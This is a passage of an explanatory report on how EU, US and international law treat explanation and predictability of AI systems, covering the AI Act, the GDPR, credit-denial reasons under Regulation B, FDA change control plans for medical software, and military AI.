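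Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where no other EU law already does. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already provides this right for some fully automated decisions. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 probably adds most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

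The GDPR right has become fairly specific. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking this kind of question, about how changes in the data would affect the result, for technical reasons.

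### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law has required a form of feature traceability in lending for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful.

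The commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. As with the scorecard described earlier, this choice can change the main reason. Suppose two lenders use the same scorecard and refuse the same applicant:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
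|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Payment history | 12 | 20 | 35 |

A lender that uses the first comparison finds shortfalls of 15 points for income and 8 for payment history, so it puts income first. A lender that uses the second comparison finds shortfalls of 18 points for income and 23 for payment history, so it puts payment history first and also follows the rule.

The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how many years would have been enough. The applicant can then trace the refusal to an input feature but still can't predict when the lender would approve an application.

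A lender that uses a neural network has to find its reasons for denying credit with an attribution method, which may be unreliable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders must give applicants specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. In 2023 it added that lenders can't pick the closest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

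### Consistent performance and feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU provision closest to requiring predictability. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity duties as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

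If accuracy is the only measure, a bank could meet this requirement and still change many individual decisions, as in the earlier example of a retrained credit model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address. But Article 15 sets no limit on such behaviour and no way to measure it. Even for accuracy and robustness, it leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

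Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's future inputs. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses most applicants from one district. If it learns only from the loans it approved, it will collect almost no evidence that people there repay, and retraining may repeat the mistake. The bank could break this loop by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and learning from their repayments.

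This rule doesn't cover every kind of drift. A bank that retrains its model on data bought from another lender may change thousands of decisions without any feedback loop. The Act relies on monitoring after release to catch other problems. According to recital 155, an explanatory passage in the Act, this monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

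### Changes planned in advance

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat this after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

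Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

For example, a bank might plan to retrain its credit model every month on the same 16 items and use a new version only if it is at least 88 percent accurate. A version with 89 percent accuracy would be within the plan, but one with 80 percent would not, even if the bank used the planned method. A version that also uses applicants' social media posts would be outside the plan too, and the bank would probably need a new assessment before using it, because the new data could affect compliance with the Act's data quality rules.

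People can learn from the plan what kind of change to expect, but the plan may not limit the effect on individuals. Article 43(4) doesn't require the bank to cap the share of applicants whose decisions change. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The bank would therefore write the plan and be the first to judge whether it had followed the plan. If the bank bought the model from another company, Article 13 would require that company to disclose the planned changes in the instructions.

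Complying with the Act is harder for a bank whose system depends on another company's language model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply. The article doesn't expressly mention notice of updates, so the bank should make sure the agreement requires it.

A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one also becomes its new provider. The original provider must then share its documentation, give access for testing and disclose known limitations and failure modes. This information would help the new provider predict the system's mistakes. But the original provider can avoid this duty if it clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

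Regulators may eventually use measurements of changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified general-purpose model legally counts as a new one. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses how to measure these changes.

### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the *Digital Omnibus*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them shortly before the first deadline. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

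| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 12, 13 and 15 are among the postponed provisions, but Article 86 isn't, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so a bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. Meanwhile, applicants may still have their rights under the GDPR.

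One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Standards turn general duties, such as making a system "sufficiently transparent", into specific steps or tests. A provider that follows standards the EU has officially adopted is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Without them, each provider has to judge how detailed a log should be or how well an explanation should match the model. In July 2026 the lawmakers still described the standards as delayed. They also told the Commission to request more standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together.

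The new dates also create a reason not to update a system. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities are an exception and must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside the rules indefinitely, even as the model becomes less accurate. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining would count as a significant change.

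### Change plans for medical devices

US medical-device rules also let companies plan changes in advance, but an outside regulator reviews the plan. The Food and Drug Administration explains its approach in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August 2025. A plan should describe:

- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make
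- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The software detects 95 percent of episodes but produces 20 false alarms a day on a typical ward. To reduce the false alarms, the company plans to retrain it on data from more hospitals, using the same sensors. It will test each version on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release it only if it still detects at least 95 percent of episodes and performs no worse for any age group. The company notes in its impact assessment that a version with fewer alarms might miss unusual cases, and it promises to restore the old version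 if this happens.

| Proposed version | Can the company release it under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Detects 96% of episodes, with 12 false alarms a day | Yes, if it also passes the checks by age group |
| Detects 93% of episodes, with 8 false alarms a day | No, because it fails the detection test |
| Predicts instability 15 minutes before it begins | No, because the plan covers only detection |

The third version might be the most useful, but doctors would use it differently. They might treat a patient who still seems well, and the tests in the plan don't show whether that would be safe. The company would probably have to apply to the FDA again.

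Developers can also set up this kind of update gate themselves, but here the regulator checks the tests and thresholds beforehand. The gate makes overall performance more predictable. A doctor can expect later versions to meet the same detection standard, but can't tell from the plan whether the alarm will sound for a particular patient.

The approach suits periodic retraining better than live learning. A company that releases four versions a year can test each one on a fixed set of patients. If the software adjusted its weights after every patient, the company would have to automate the tests or prove in advance that no adjustment could take the software outside the approved limits.

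### Military AI

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2), but predictability is an explicit demand in debates about military AI. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that people widely regard predictability and understandability as vital in AI systems. Holland Michel summarises these as demands that AI do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons.

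Under the law of war, a commander has to judge before an attack whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This makes predictability especially important, since an explanation afterwards can't undo the attack.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposed ban goes further than the AI Act's rules, because it would make such a weapon illegal however accurate it was on average. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in a UN expert group, whose task was to draft elements of a possible agreement for a treaty conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a common standard.

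Any such standard would have to specify how predictable a weapon must be, and in what conditions. According to Holland Michel, the appropriate level may vary with each use. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies tanks in 99 percent of tests in an open desert. That figure may be a good guide to another attack in the desert, but not to one near a town, where there are buses and farm vehicles. The enemy also has reason to create unfamiliar conditions, for example by disguising its tanks. The commander would need to know how the weapon performs in those conditions, or keep it out of places where nobody has tested it.
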